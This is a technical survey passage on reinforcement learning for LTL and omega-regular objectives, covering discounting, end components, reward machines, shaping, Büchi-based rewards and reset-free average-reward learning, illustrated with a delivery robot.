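3. End the episode at that point, and also when the automaton enters a state such as "failed", from which it can never accept.

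Each run then earns 1 in total if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so the average total reward is the satisfaction probability.

A standard algorithm for learning from such a reward is Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q(x, a) for every state x (here a pair) and action a, which stands for the reward still to come if the agent takes a in x and acts as well as possible afterwards. After a step from x to x′ with reward r, the program updates

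Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [ r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a) ],

where α is a step size that shrinks over time. With a discount factor γ below 1, the estimates converge to the correct discounted values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. But a run that reaches the goal at step k now earns γᵏ instead of 1, so the learner maximises something other than the satisfaction probability.

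### How discounting changes the best policy

The earlier choice between a shortcut and a slow lift, adapted from Jothimurugan and colleagues, shows how large the difference can be. The lift comes with probability ε = 0.001 at each step, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step at the goal. With γ = 0.99, the expected return is 49.5 for the shortcut and about 8.9 for the lift, although only the lift satisfies F goal with probability 1. Giving the reward only once, when the agent reaches the goal, divides both returns by 100 without changing their ranking.

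The lift gives the higher expected discounted return only if γ > 1/(1 + ε), which here means a discount factor above about 0.999. If the lift came once in a million steps, γ would have to exceed 0.999999.

Using a different reward, such as one with a small bonus for waiting at the lift, does not solve the problem in general. Alur and colleagues proved that there is a set of states, actions and labels for which, given any reward and discount factor, some transition probabilities make a policy optimal for the discounted reward but not for F goal. The example of the shortcut and the lift is enough to prove this, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

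1. Suppose the shortcut always succeeds and the lift never comes. Only the shortcut satisfies F goal, so it must earn more than the lift, by some margin m > 0.
2. Choose t so large that all rewards after step t are worth at most m/2 together. This is possible because γᵗ/(1 − γ) tends to 0.
3. Now let the lift come with a probability so small that the robot almost certainly waits longer than t steps. Up to step t it earns what it earned before, so its return rises by little more than m/2.
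4. Let the shortcut fail with a tiny probability, which barely lowers its return. The shortcut still earns more, but the lift satisfies F goal with probability 1 and the shortcut does not.

The argument does not restrict how much of the history the reward can depend on, so the theorem also covers rewards that depend on all of it. A similar proof works for safety properties.

The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the reward and the discount factor before knowing the probabilities, and doesn't modify the environment. For any particular MDP, a discount factor close enough to 1 works, but how close depends on the unknown probabilities. The theorem also doesn't cover average reward. If the agent earns 1 at every step after reaching the goal, its long-run average reward equals the satisfaction probability, but learning algorithms for average reward need further assumptions about the MDP to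 converge.

A deadline removes the difficulty. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that if the robot must deliver within H steps, the designer can give the reward at step H instead of on delivery. Every success is then discounted by the same factor, so ranking policies by expected discounted reward is the same as ranking them by their probability of satisfying the specification.

Alur and colleagues left open whether a program could modify the environment, without knowing its probabilities, so that a fixed reward works for every LTL formula. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) overstates the theorem by citing it as ruling out any reduction from reachability to discounted rewards.

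### Why removing the discount is not enough

With γ = 1 the learner has the right objective, but its estimates can settle on wrong values. The highest probability V(x) of reaching the goal from x satisfies the Bellman equation

V(x) = 1 if x is a goal state, and otherwise V(x) = maxₐ Σ P(x, a, x′) · V(x′).

This equation can have many solutions, of which the true probabilities are the smallest. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, give an example that needs only one state with a choice. Suppose the robot is in a lobby, where it can wait or take the shortcut. Waiting leaves it in the lobby, so the equation requires only that

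Q(wait) = max( Q(wait), Q(shortcut) ).

Since Q(shortcut) = 0.5, any value of Q(wait) of at least 0.5 is a solution. Updates don't change an estimate of Q(wait) = 0.8, so a learner with that estimate waits forever and never delivers.

Starting all estimates at 0 does not prevent this. Suppose the robot's first attempt at the shortcut succeeds and raises Q(shortcut) to 1. The robot then waits once, which copies the 1 to Q(wait). Further attempts bring Q(shortcut) down towards 0.5, but Q(wait) cannot fall, because each update moves it towards a number at least as large as itself. A discount would shrink Q(wait) a little every time the robot waited.

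### Bounds and the merging of end components

Bounded value iteration makes this kind of error visible. The program keeps a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the true probability for every state. L starts at 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, and U starts at 1 everywhere. The program repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to both. The true probability always lies between them, so the program can stop once the gap is small.

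Palasamudram and colleagues show how a loop keeps the gap from closing. In a robot version of their example, the robot leaves a hall and reaches the desk with probability 0.5. Otherwise it ends up in one of two storerooms, whose only doors lead to each other.

| | Hall: L | Hall: U | Storerooms: L | Storerooms: U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one update | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
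| After a million updates | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After merging the storerooms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each storeroom's upper bound is computed from the other's, so both stay at 1 even though the robot can never get out. According to *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024), upper bounds converge to a wrong value only if the model contains end components.

Merging each end component into a single state fixes this problem. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) explains that merging does not change the values, because all states in an end component already have the same value. They do because the agent can travel from any of them to any other with probability 1. The merged state keeps the actions that can lead out. If there are none and the component contains no goal, the merged state's value is 0.

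If the merged state has exits, its value is that of the best exit. Suppose one storeroom had a hatch that led to the desk with probability 0.3 and to a dead end otherwise. The merged state would then have value 0.3, and the hall would have value 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.65. To turn these values into a policy, the program must also find a way for the robot to get from the other storeroom to the hatch.

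A learner has to do all this with estimated probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues use an update rule from *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019). The rule replaces each transition probability with a cautious lower estimate and assigns the leftover probability a value of 0 in L and 1 in U. If the robot has left the hall 100 times and reached the desk on 50 of them, a 95 per cent confidence margin is about 0.14. After merging, the bounds for the hall are about 0.36 and 0.64, and they move closer together as the robot makes more attempts.

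The learner also cannot be sure that a loop is closed, because a storeroom may have an exit that the robot has not yet found. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, then 299 attempts at an action have at least a 95 per cent chance of revealing any given exit it can lead to. Palasamudram and colleagues do not assume that this minimum is known, so they guess a smaller value at each stage.

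### Undiscounted learning without a model

Bounded value iteration has to store estimates of the transition probabilities. Two methods from 2026 avoid this, and they treat loops differently.

Xuan and Wang use the discount only to find hopeless states. A policy's discounted value is 0 exactly where its probability of reaching the goal is 0, whatever the discount factor, so discounting cannot distort the answer to this yes-or-no question. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

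1. Estimate the discounted value of the current policy in every state.
2. Fix the value at 0 wherever the estimate is below a small threshold.
3. Estimate the undiscounted probabilities in the remaining states, where the Bellman equation for this policy now has only one solution.
4. Change the policy's action in a state only if another action is strictly better.

The last condition keeps the robot from switching back to waiting in the lobby, which appears exactly as good as the shortcut. Xuan and Wang prove that the algorithm stops at an optimal policy, provided the estimates converge and the threshold is below the smallest positive discounted value. That value may be tiny, since with γ = 0.99 a state 500 steps from the goal has a discounted value of at most 0.0066, and the designer does not know these distances in advance. The method also needs a simulator that can try any action in any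 state, which is impossible on a physical robot.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, proved that ordinary Q-learning with γ = 1 converges to the correct probabilities of reaching a goal state if no end component lies among the non-terminal states. ("MEC" stands for maximal end component, an end component not contained in a larger one.) The algorithm fixes the value of goal states at 1 and of other terminal states at 0.

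Their proof uses the expected time until the episode ends in place of a discount factor. Let T(x) be the longest expected time to termination from x under any policy, which is finite when there are no such end components. After one step, the expected remaining time is at most T(x) − 1. If the error in every state x is at most c · T(x), one exact update therefore lowers this bound to c · (T(x) − 1). When T is at most 100, errors measured relative to T(x) shrink by at least 1 per cent per round, as they would with a discount factor of 0.99, but without discounting distorting the values. Sampling adds noise, which averages out over repeated visits.

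The theorem covers the choice between the shortcut and the lift, because the lift may come at any step and waiting for it does not form an end component. It does not cover the lobby where the robot can wait forever.

Chang and Bansal tested their algorithm, Quasar, on nine standard verification models with up to 27,766 states, and compared it with the staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues. Three of the models contained end components, which Chang and Bansal merged beforehand. A version of Quasar that replays each episode backwards estimated the initial state's value to within 0.01 on all nine models. On the six models where the true value is 1, it needed 5 to 215 samples. The staged algorithm reached that accuracy on only two models, using 28 million and 930 million samples.

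These counts are weaker evidence about the policies than they appear to be. Backward replay copies the reward of the first successful episode back to the initial state, so the estimate there is exactly 1 after a single success. In the lift example, one lucky shortcut would bring the error to 0, even though the policy would still prefer the shortcut and succeed half the time. The two models with intermediate values are a harder test, and Quasar needed about 10,000 samples on one and 10 million on the other. On the remaining model the true value is 0.00002, so the initial estimate of 0 was already accurate enough, and the final error was still 0.00002. The comparison also leaves out a strength of the staged algorithm, whose policies typically became optimal by its second stage, long before its bounds closed.

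Chang and Bansal call Quasar the first model-free algorithm with a convergence guarantee for reachability, but Xuan and Wang had already published one in August, and theirs allows end components. Quasar has the advantage of needing no threshold. Chang and Bansal say the next step is to extend it to general MDPs.

### Sparse rewards and reward machines

Even with the right objective, a reward that arrives only on completion can make learning slow or unstable, as *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) notes. Suppose a task has three stages, and a robot that explores at random completes each stage with probability 0.01 per episode once it has completed the previous ones. It then completes the whole task in one episode out of a million on average, and until that happens all its value estimates stay at 0.

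One remedy is to give the learner the task's structure as a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads the label sets and outputs a reward with each transition. The three-state automaton for (¬spill) U goal becomes a reward machine if the transition from "waiting" to "done" gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. Because the machine is known, the learner can use each step to update its estimates for every machine state at once. For example, moving down a corridor has the same result before a delivery as after it, so one such movement provides data for both cases.

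*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) tested an algorithm that receives the reward machine and learns the environment's transitions separately. On office delivery tasks in a grid world, it needed about a hundred times fewer samples than the best published alternatives, and in one case a thousand times fewer. If the reward machine is not given, the learner can try to infer one from its traces, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025). A designer who starts from a formula does not need to infer a machine, because the formula determines the automaton.

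### Shaping that preserves the optimal policy

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide the agent. Most additions can change which policy is best, but one kind cannot. Choose a function Φ on the states, called a potential, and add γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) to the reward for each step from x to x′. Over a run from x₀ to x_T, all the potentials in between cancel, which leaves

shaped return = original return + γᵀ Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀).

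*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the rest of the proof. The initial state does not depend on the policy, and the term γᵀ Φ(x_T) goes to zero as T grows if γ < 1 and Φ is bounded. The returns of all policies therefore shift by the same amount, whatever the transition probabilities.

In episodic tasks, T is finite, so the potential must be 0 in every terminal state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this condition and adds that potential-based shaping is the only form that preserves the optimal policy without assumptions about the rewards and transitions. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately breaks the condition by keeping non-zero potentials at the end of episodes to speed up learning, then corrects the resulting bias later in its procedure.

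The guarantee preserves only the ranking of policies by discounted return, so if the discount already favours the shortcut over the lift, shaping does not help. With γ = 1, a robot that makes some progress and then waits forever keeps the potential it has gained. Shaping can also leave the optimum unchanged without speeding up learning. When Goodall and Belardinelli added potentials based on the automaton to their model-free method in a grid world, learning became less stable and ended at a worse policy. Potentials based on cycles in the automaton improved the same method, but both kinds made a different Q-learning method collapse to a policy that was safe but earned no reward.

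### Distance to acceptance

Kwon and colleagues derive intermediate rewards from the automaton. An accepting state has distance 0. For any other state from which acceptance is possible, the program adds two numbers for each possible next state, and takes the smallest sum: the next state's distance, and

log₂( number of all label sets / number of label sets that cause the transition ).

Their robot must collect an orange flag and a blue flag and avoid a yellow one. Three propositions give eight label sets, four of which contain orange, so a robot that already has the blue flag is at distance log₂(8/4) = 1. The initial state is at distance log₂(8/2) = 2 because two of the label sets contain both orange and blue. The distance reflects the formula and not the building, so these two sets count even if the flags lie in different cells and the robot cannot collect both at once.

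The simplest progress reward equals the reduction in distance. Kwon and colleagues compare three policies with γ = 0.9. The first collects a flag at step 10 and never finishes, the second collects the flags at steps 16 and 20, and the third runs into the yellow flag at step 5. The table shows their returns under this reward, along with returns under two other rewards, calculated from the same step counts.

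| Reward | One flag, unfinished | Both flags | Yellow flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on completion only | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Progress | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 on completion, with progress as a potential | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Progress, with a penalty for steps without progress | −1.15 | −1.33 | −0.69 |
| Adaptive progress, after one update | 0.39 | 13.85 | 0 |
| Adaptive progress with the penalty, after one update | −0.52 | 12.97 | −0.35 |

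The progress reward favours the policy that never finishes, because that policy reaches its only flag early. Adding a penalty makes the problem worse, because the robot can reduce its total penalty by ending the episode on the yellow flag. Using progress as a potential instead preserves the original ranking of the policies. The robot earns a reward for the first flag but loses it if the episode ends before it reaches the second.

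### Adaptive rewards

Kwon and colleagues adapt the rewards during training. After every N episodes, the program checks how often the robot completes the task. If the rate is too low, it adds a constant θ to the distance of every automaton state except those closer to acceptance than the best one reached so far. This raises the reward for the next advance toward acceptance by θ. With θ = 100, the reward for reaching the final flag rises from 1 to 101, and finishing the task becomes the best policy.

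The guarantee for a fixed potential does not apply here because the reward changes. Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical theory covers only potentials that stay the same over time. Kwon and colleagues prove instead that, after some number of updates, an optimal policy for the reward makes the best possible progress through the automaton. They measure progress by the best automaton state that a policy can reach with positive probability, however small. Both the shortcut and the lift count as full progress, so the theorem does not guarantee the highest probability of satisfying the property.

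They tested the method in an office, a taxi grid, a box of floating balls and a simulated running robot. Each environment had a deterministic version, a noisy version and a version in which part of the task was impossible, with 10 trials per method. The baselines were three reward-machine algorithms with potential-based shaping and a simple progress reward. Agents trained with the adaptive rewards generally learned better policies sooner, and reached a success rate of 1 in most deterministic environments. In the noisy office, two of the reward-machine algorithms did better, possibly because the adaptive agent learned to go to the nearest coffee machine, which left it a longer route to the mail and the office.

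The advantage was largest in the impossible tasks, where the baselines failed to learn. Every policy satisfies the formula with probability 0 in these tasks, so the comparison measures how many sub-goals the agent completes. A designer may well want the agent to complete as many as it can, but the formula does not specify this.

### Decomposition into subtasks

Progress rewards can also lead an agent into a dead end. In an example from Jothimurugan and colleagues, a warehouse robot must visit one of two corners, C₁ or C₂, and then go to region B, avoiding obstacles throughout. Only C₁ has a direct path to B. Reaching either corner earns the same reward, so an agent that first learns to reach C₂ may struggle to get to B.

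Their algorithm DiRL plans over the whole task instead. It builds a graph from the specification, with a node for each region and an edge for each subtask, such as "reach C₁ from the start without touching an obstacle". It trains a separate policy for each edge, estimates that policy's probability of success, and looks for the path with the highest product of probabilities. If the robot reaches C₁ with probability 0.8 and continues to B with probability 0.9, that path scores 0.72. If it reaches C₂ with probability 0.95 but gets from there to B with probability 0.1, the path through C₂ scores 0.095.

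Training the policy for the edge from C₁ to B requires knowing where in C₁ the robot will start. DiRL determines this by running the best policies it has learned so far, so it trains the edges in order of distance from the start, much as Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest paths. In a simulated pick-and-place task for a robot arm, DiRL outperformed earlier methods with fewer than 400,000 samples.

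DiRL does not guarantee an optimal policy. The policy for the first edge maximises only the probability of reaching C₁, so it may bring the robot to a spot in C₁ from which B is hard to reach.

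## Learning to satisfy recurrence and other liveness properties

With a co-safety property, a designer can reward the agent as soon as it succeeds. But no finite trace confirms G F dock, so a program that waited until the formula was certainly true would never give the reward.

Rewarding the agent for reaching an accepting end component is not enough either, as the example of the robot pacing the east wing corridor showed. The agent must also keep taking accepting transitions there. Most methods base their rewards on accepting transitions, which the program can recognise without knowing the end components because the automaton marks them.

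### Why paying for every accepting transition fails

The simplest reward is 1 for each accepting transition, which for G F dock means 1 for each step at the dock. Suppose a robot can choose between a patrol and a gamble. The patrol reaches the dock every tenth step. The gamble leads with probability 0.5 to a room where the robot can dock at every step, and otherwise to a room with no dock and no way out. The average reward is 0.1 for the patrol and 0.5 for the gamble, so the learner gambles, although the patrol satisfies G F dock with probability 1 and the gamble only with probability 0.5. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses this comparison to explain that the frequency of accepting transitions is irrelevant as long as they never stop.

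Discounting does not help. The discounted rewards are 1/(1 − γ¹⁰) for the patrol and 0.5/(1 − γ) for the gamble, or about 10.5 and 50 with γ = 0.99. Raising γ eventually corrected the ranking of the shortcut and the lift, but here the gamble has the higher discounted reward for every γ above about 0.5, and the ratio of its reward to the patrol's rises to five as γ approaches 1.

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives a similar example in which the certain option accepts every second step and the gamble succeeds with probability α, between 0.5 and 1. By the paper's formula, the gamble has the higher discounted value only if γ > 1/α − 1, so a small enough γ would avoid the mistake in this example, although the paper concludes that no discount factor does. But a learner with such a small γ gives little weight to anything more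 than a few steps away, which makes it useless for most tasks.

### Rewards from Rabin pairs

Sadigh and colleagues took the rewards from a deterministic Rabin automaton. For each pair (Bᵢ, Gᵢ), where a run should visit Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often, they defined a separate reward function:

ρᵢ = −R₋ for a transition in Bᵢ, R₊ for a transition in Gᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

For F G dock, this rewards the robot for each step at the dock and penalises it for each step elsewhere. The claim was that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then there is a pair for which every policy that maximises the discounted reward also satisfies it with probability 1, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the ratio R₋/R₊ is high enough.

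Hahn and colleagues refuted this claim with two counterexamples. One is a gamble like the one above. A recurrence property such as G F dock needs only one pair, with no states to avoid, so ρ reduces to a reward for every visit and the choice of R₋ has no effect.

The other counterexample uses an automaton with two pairs. In a version for the delivery robot, the robot must eventually stay forever at either the east dock or the west dock, and must never spill. A lift takes it from the hall to either dock with equal probability. If it leaves a dock, it returns to the hall half the time and spills half the time. The best policy takes the lift once and stays wherever it arrives, which satisfies the formula with probability 1. But the reward for the east pair is zero at the west dock, so a robot that arrives there leaves and tries again. Starting from the hall, its probability V of ending up in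 the east satisfies V = 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 · V, so V = 2/3, and it spills in the remaining third of runs. The reward for the west pair causes the same problem with the docks exchanged.

This formula expresses a persistence property, so it has a one-pair automaton, which would avoid the problem. Other formulas, such as some reactivity properties, need more than one pair. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) repaired the approach by adding the index of a Rabin pair to the state, so that a single learning problem covers all pairs. The number of states grows only linearly, and the method also works against an opponent. Learning converges to an optimal strategy if the discount factor exceeds a threshold, but the threshold depends on the unknown environment.

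### A reward that stops growing

The Büchi condition has no transitions to avoid, and limit-deterministic Büchi automata can express every omega-regular property. The methods that use them share one idea. Let N be the number of accepting transitions in a run, and score the run by

1 − ζᴺ, with ζ slightly below 1.

A run without accepting transitions scores 0. Each further accepting transition adds less than the one before, and a run with infinitely many accepting transitions scores exactly 1, however far apart they are. The patrol therefore scores 1 and the gamble 0.5, which are their true satisfaction probabilities.

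Hahn and colleagues obtain this score by turning the problem into one of reachability:

1. Build the product MDP with a suitable limit-deterministic automaton.
2. Add a target state. Each accepting transition leads to the target with probability 1 − ζ, and otherwise continues as before.
3. Learn a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the target.

The added probability exists only in the training program and does not change the real robot's dynamics. A run with N accepting transitions reaches the target with probability 1 − ζᴺ.

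The score overvalues runs that take some accepting transitions and then take no more. Suppose a third route passes the dock at each of its first twenty steps and then leads to a place without one. It never satisfies G F dock, but with ζ = 0.9 it scores 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88 and ranks above the gamble. With ζ = 0.99 it scores 0.18, and the ranking is correct.

Since 1 − ζᴺ is at most N(1 − ζ), the excess is at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its final end component. Hahn and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for the score is optimal for the formula if

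(1 − ζ) · f_max < δ.

Here f_max is the largest f of any positional policy on the product, and δ is the difference in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the best non-optimal one. If the choice is between the gamble and the route with twenty visits, f_max is 20 and δ is 0.5, so any ζ above 0.975 works. In an unknown environment, the designer knows neither number. But if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ works, because only a policy that never fails can reach the target with certainty.

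One experiment shows that this exception can fail in practice. The agent chose between two chains of states. One had accepting transitions all along but ended in a component without any, and the other had none until it reached an accepting component. The best satisfaction probability was 1, so every ζ should have worked. With a low ζ, however, Q-learning gave both chains practically the same value, because 1 − ζᴺ was already close to 1 at the end of the wrong chain. The resulting policy mixed the two chains and succeeded half the time. Its success probability jumped to 1 only when ζ was high enough for Q-learning to distinguish their values. On all 21 models tested, which had up to 122 states, the learned probabilities agreed with those that a model checker computed from the full model.

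Even correct values do not determine a good policy. At the dock, staying and walking once around the corridor both have value 1, because the robot can still dock after the walk. A robot that always breaks the tie in favour of the corridor never docks. Hahn and colleagues' software avoids this by choosing at random among all actions with the highest value.

A high ζ also delays the reward. With ζ = 0.99, the robot needs 100 dockings on average to reach the target, or about 1,000 steps of patrol. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) call this delay the main drawback of the reduction because it requires long training episodes. They replace the delayed reward with a shaped reward that is equivalent to discounting with a biased discount factor.

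### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues had already paid the agent directly and used a discount that depends on the state:

- In an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B.
- In every other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ.

If γ were exactly 1, a run with N accepting visits would earn 1 − γ_Bᴺ, the same score as before. A γ below 1 rules out the false solutions on which undiscounted Q-learning can settle, at the cost of a small penalty for the steps between visits. The theorem requires γ to approach 1 faster than γ_B does, in the sense that

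(1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B) → 0 as γ → 1.

Under this condition, the value of every policy converges to its probability of satisfying the formula. Since there are finitely many positional policies, those with the highest value also have the highest probability of satisfying the formula once γ exceeds some threshold.

The table compares the three routes under the rewards described so far. The discounted rewards are multiplied by 1 − γ to put them on the same scale.

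| Reward | Patrol | Gamble | Twenty visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 per docking, average | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 per docking, γ = 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1 − ζᴺ, ζ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1 − ζᴺ, ζ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Ordinary discounting ranks the patrol last, below a robot that never docks again after step 20. The last row uses the two discount factors from Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments. They suit a patrol with a ten-step cycle, but if the robot reached the dock only every 2,000 steps, the patrol's value would fall to about 0.34 and the learner would gamble. The threshold for γ depends on how long the robot needs between visits, which is unknown before training.

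In one case study, a robot in a 20-cell grid had to settle in one of two kinds of safe cell and avoid unsafe ones. The formula has the same form as the two-dock requirement on which the Rabin rewards fail. The shortest path from one corner carried a 0.2 risk of entering an unsafe cell, and after 100,000 episodes the robot had learned a detour without that risk. In another case study, a robot had to check on a baby repeatedly, return to its charger between checks, and alert an adult if the baby woke. The automaton for this formula has 47 states, and the robot learned the whole routine.

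### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues remove the remaining discount between visits in a scheme called eventual discounting. The agent earns 1 in each accepting state, and the discount factor is γ in accepting states and 1 everywhere else. A run with N accepting visits therefore earns 1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ). Multiplied by 1 − γ, this is again the score 1 − ζᴺ with ζ = γ, so eventual discounting has the same optimal policies as the reachability scheme. It has the advantages of rewarding the agent from the first visit on and using only one parameter.

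They also bound the error for a given γ instead of only proving that a threshold exists. The optimal policy for the discounted reward falls short of the highest satisfaction probability by at most

2 · log(1/γ) · O_max,

where O_max is the largest expected number of accepting visits, over all policies, in runs that violate the formula. With γ = 0.99 and O_max = 20, the loss is at most 0.40. With γ = 0.999 it is at most 0.04.

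O_max is finite if the environment has finitely many states and actions, but it can be very large. Suppose each visit to the dock carries a 0.0001 chance of falling down a shaft. The robot docks about 10,000 times before it falls, so with γ = 0.99 the bound is about 200, which is too large to constrain a probability. The score is also badly wrong. A robot that uses this dock eventually falls with probability 1, yet it scores 0.99, more than a robot that satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. Only a γ above about 0.9991 ranks the two correctly. In continuous environments O_max can be infinite, because there may be policies that succeed for an arbitrarily long time before failing. Voloshin and colleagues reply that a computer can represent only finitely many policies, which keeps O_max finite but does not keep the bound small enough to be useful.

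To make rewards less rare, the method reuses each recorded step for every automaton state, as reward-machine methods do, but it also inserts the jumps of a limit-deterministic automaton. For policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and need whole trajectories, it recomputes the sequence of automaton states. This clearly sped up learning in every environment except a driving simulator. The final policies appeared to do what the formulas required, but the evidence is mostly drawings of single trajectories, because there was no practical way to compute satisfaction probabilities in the continuous environments.

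### Average reward with memory

All these schemes have a parameter whose safe value depends on the environment. Average reward seems a natural alternative because it has no discount factor to choose, but it needs a better reward function than one that rewards each visit.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that no reward based only on the current transition is enough, even if the designer knows all the probabilities. The proof uses the car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. Let r be the reward for staying at home for one step. A car that visits the station once and then stays at home forever has a long-run average reward of r, because a few early steps do not affect the average. A car that never leaves home has the same average but violates the requirement, so no choice of rewards can make only the satisfying policies optimal. A reward machine solves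 the problem by counting visits and giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one.

The general construction is easiest to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are.

1. Find accepting end components that allow exactly one action in each state. Every accepting end component contains one of these.
2. Choose enough of them to cover every state that lies in any of them, and assign each such state to one component.
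3. Pay 1 for every step in these states, whether or not the step is accepting.
4. If the agent ever deviates from the assigned action, pay 0 from then on.

Allowing only one action per state prevents the robot from pacing the corridor. If it follows the assigned actions forever, it repeatedly passes through the whole component, including the dock. Because every step gives the same reward, the patrol has an average reward of 1 and the gamble 0.5.

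No policy's average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, because every run with an average reward of 1 stays in an accepting component and so satisfies the formula with probability 1. Conversely, any policy can be modified to take the assigned actions from the moment it reaches an accepting component, and the modified policy's average reward is at least the original's satisfaction probability. The maximum average reward therefore equals the maximum satisfaction probability, and a policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is also within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability.

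If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the reward machine has to record every transition it sees and recompute the components after each discovery. A new transition also cancels an earlier penalty for deviating. The machine may at first reward a component that is not closed. But if the robot keeps taking the same actions there, it will eventually experience every transition they can cause, including a fall down the shaft, and the machine will then stop rewarding that component.

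The machine reads states and actions as well as labels, so the theorem of Alur and colleagues that rules out such a translation for machines that read only labels does not apply to it. The main obstacle to using the machine is its size. With 20 possible transitions in the product, it could have recorded any of about a million sets of transitions. If the possible transitions are known, the machine needs only one more state than the Rabin automaton.

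Standard algorithms for average reward assume that the agent can always return to states it has left, which is not true in this product. The paper therefore solves a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the permitted error is 1/k and the permitted probability of failure is 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Because there are finitely many positional policies, every successful round after some point returns an optimal one. No parameter depends on the environment, but the algorithm cannot detect when the last failed round has occurred.

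### Learning in one unbroken lifetime

The methods described so far rely on episodes, but a robot in a real building may have to learn without resets. Kazemi and colleagues show how to learn without resets for absolute liveness properties, which no early mistake can violate.

They assume that the environment is *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other state. The best satisfaction probability of an absolute liveness property is then either 0 or 1. If the robot can satisfy the property from some state, it can travel there first, because the steps it takes on the way don't affect whether the property is satisfied. The assumption also rules out the gamble, whose bad outcome is a room with no exit. Giving a reward of 1 for each accepting transition is therefore no longer a problem in itself.

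The learning algorithm, Differential Q-learning, keeps an estimate r̄ of the average reward per step and corrects its values by a multiple of

r − r̄ + maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a).

It uses the same quantity to correct r̄. It is guaranteed to converge if the product is communicating, but the product may not be, even for an absolute liveness property in a communicating environment. For example, an automaton for (F G dock) ∨ (F G ¬dock) can commit to either half of the formula but never switch afterwards. An agent that commits to the wrong half early would never learn about the other half.

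The repair is an extra action that returns the automaton to its initial state while the robot stays where it is. The rewards are

- c, a negative number, for a reset of the automaton
- 1 for an accepting transition
- 0 for any other transition.

The resets let the agent get from any reachable pair in the product to any other. Finitely many resets are harmless, because the automaton accepts what follows the last one, and an absolute liveness property that holds from some point on also holds for the whole trace.

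Endless resets would be a way to cheat. A cycle of nine accepting transitions and one reset could violate F G dock forever and still earn (9 + c)/10 per step. With c = 0 that is 0.9, more than many honest policies earn. Kazemi and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty prevents this:

1. A policy that eventually stops resetting has an average reward of at least 0.
2. Let p_min be a lower bound on how often a positional policy resets in the long run, among those that never stop. If c < −1/p_min, all of these have a negative average reward, so none is optimal.
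3. Suppose the best average reward is positive. An optimal policy must then earn it in every part of the product where the run can settle, since otherwise the agent could move to a better part. Each such part contains an accepting transition, so the policy satisfies the property with probability 1.
4. If the best average reward is 0, no policy can keep taking accepting transitions, and all policies are equally good.

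The argument covers positional policies on the product, the kind the algorithm learns. A policy with unlimited memory could reset after one accepting step, then after two, then after three, and so on. The penalties would become so rare that the average reward would approach 1, even though the robot kept leaving the dock.

The assumption about the environment can be relaxed slightly to allow some states that the agent leaves for good, but the requirement must then be a fairness property. For example, F goal would not work if the only goal were in an entrance hall that the robot cannot re-enter, because the robot could leave before reaching it. What happens in the hall does not affect whether the robot satisfies G F dock.

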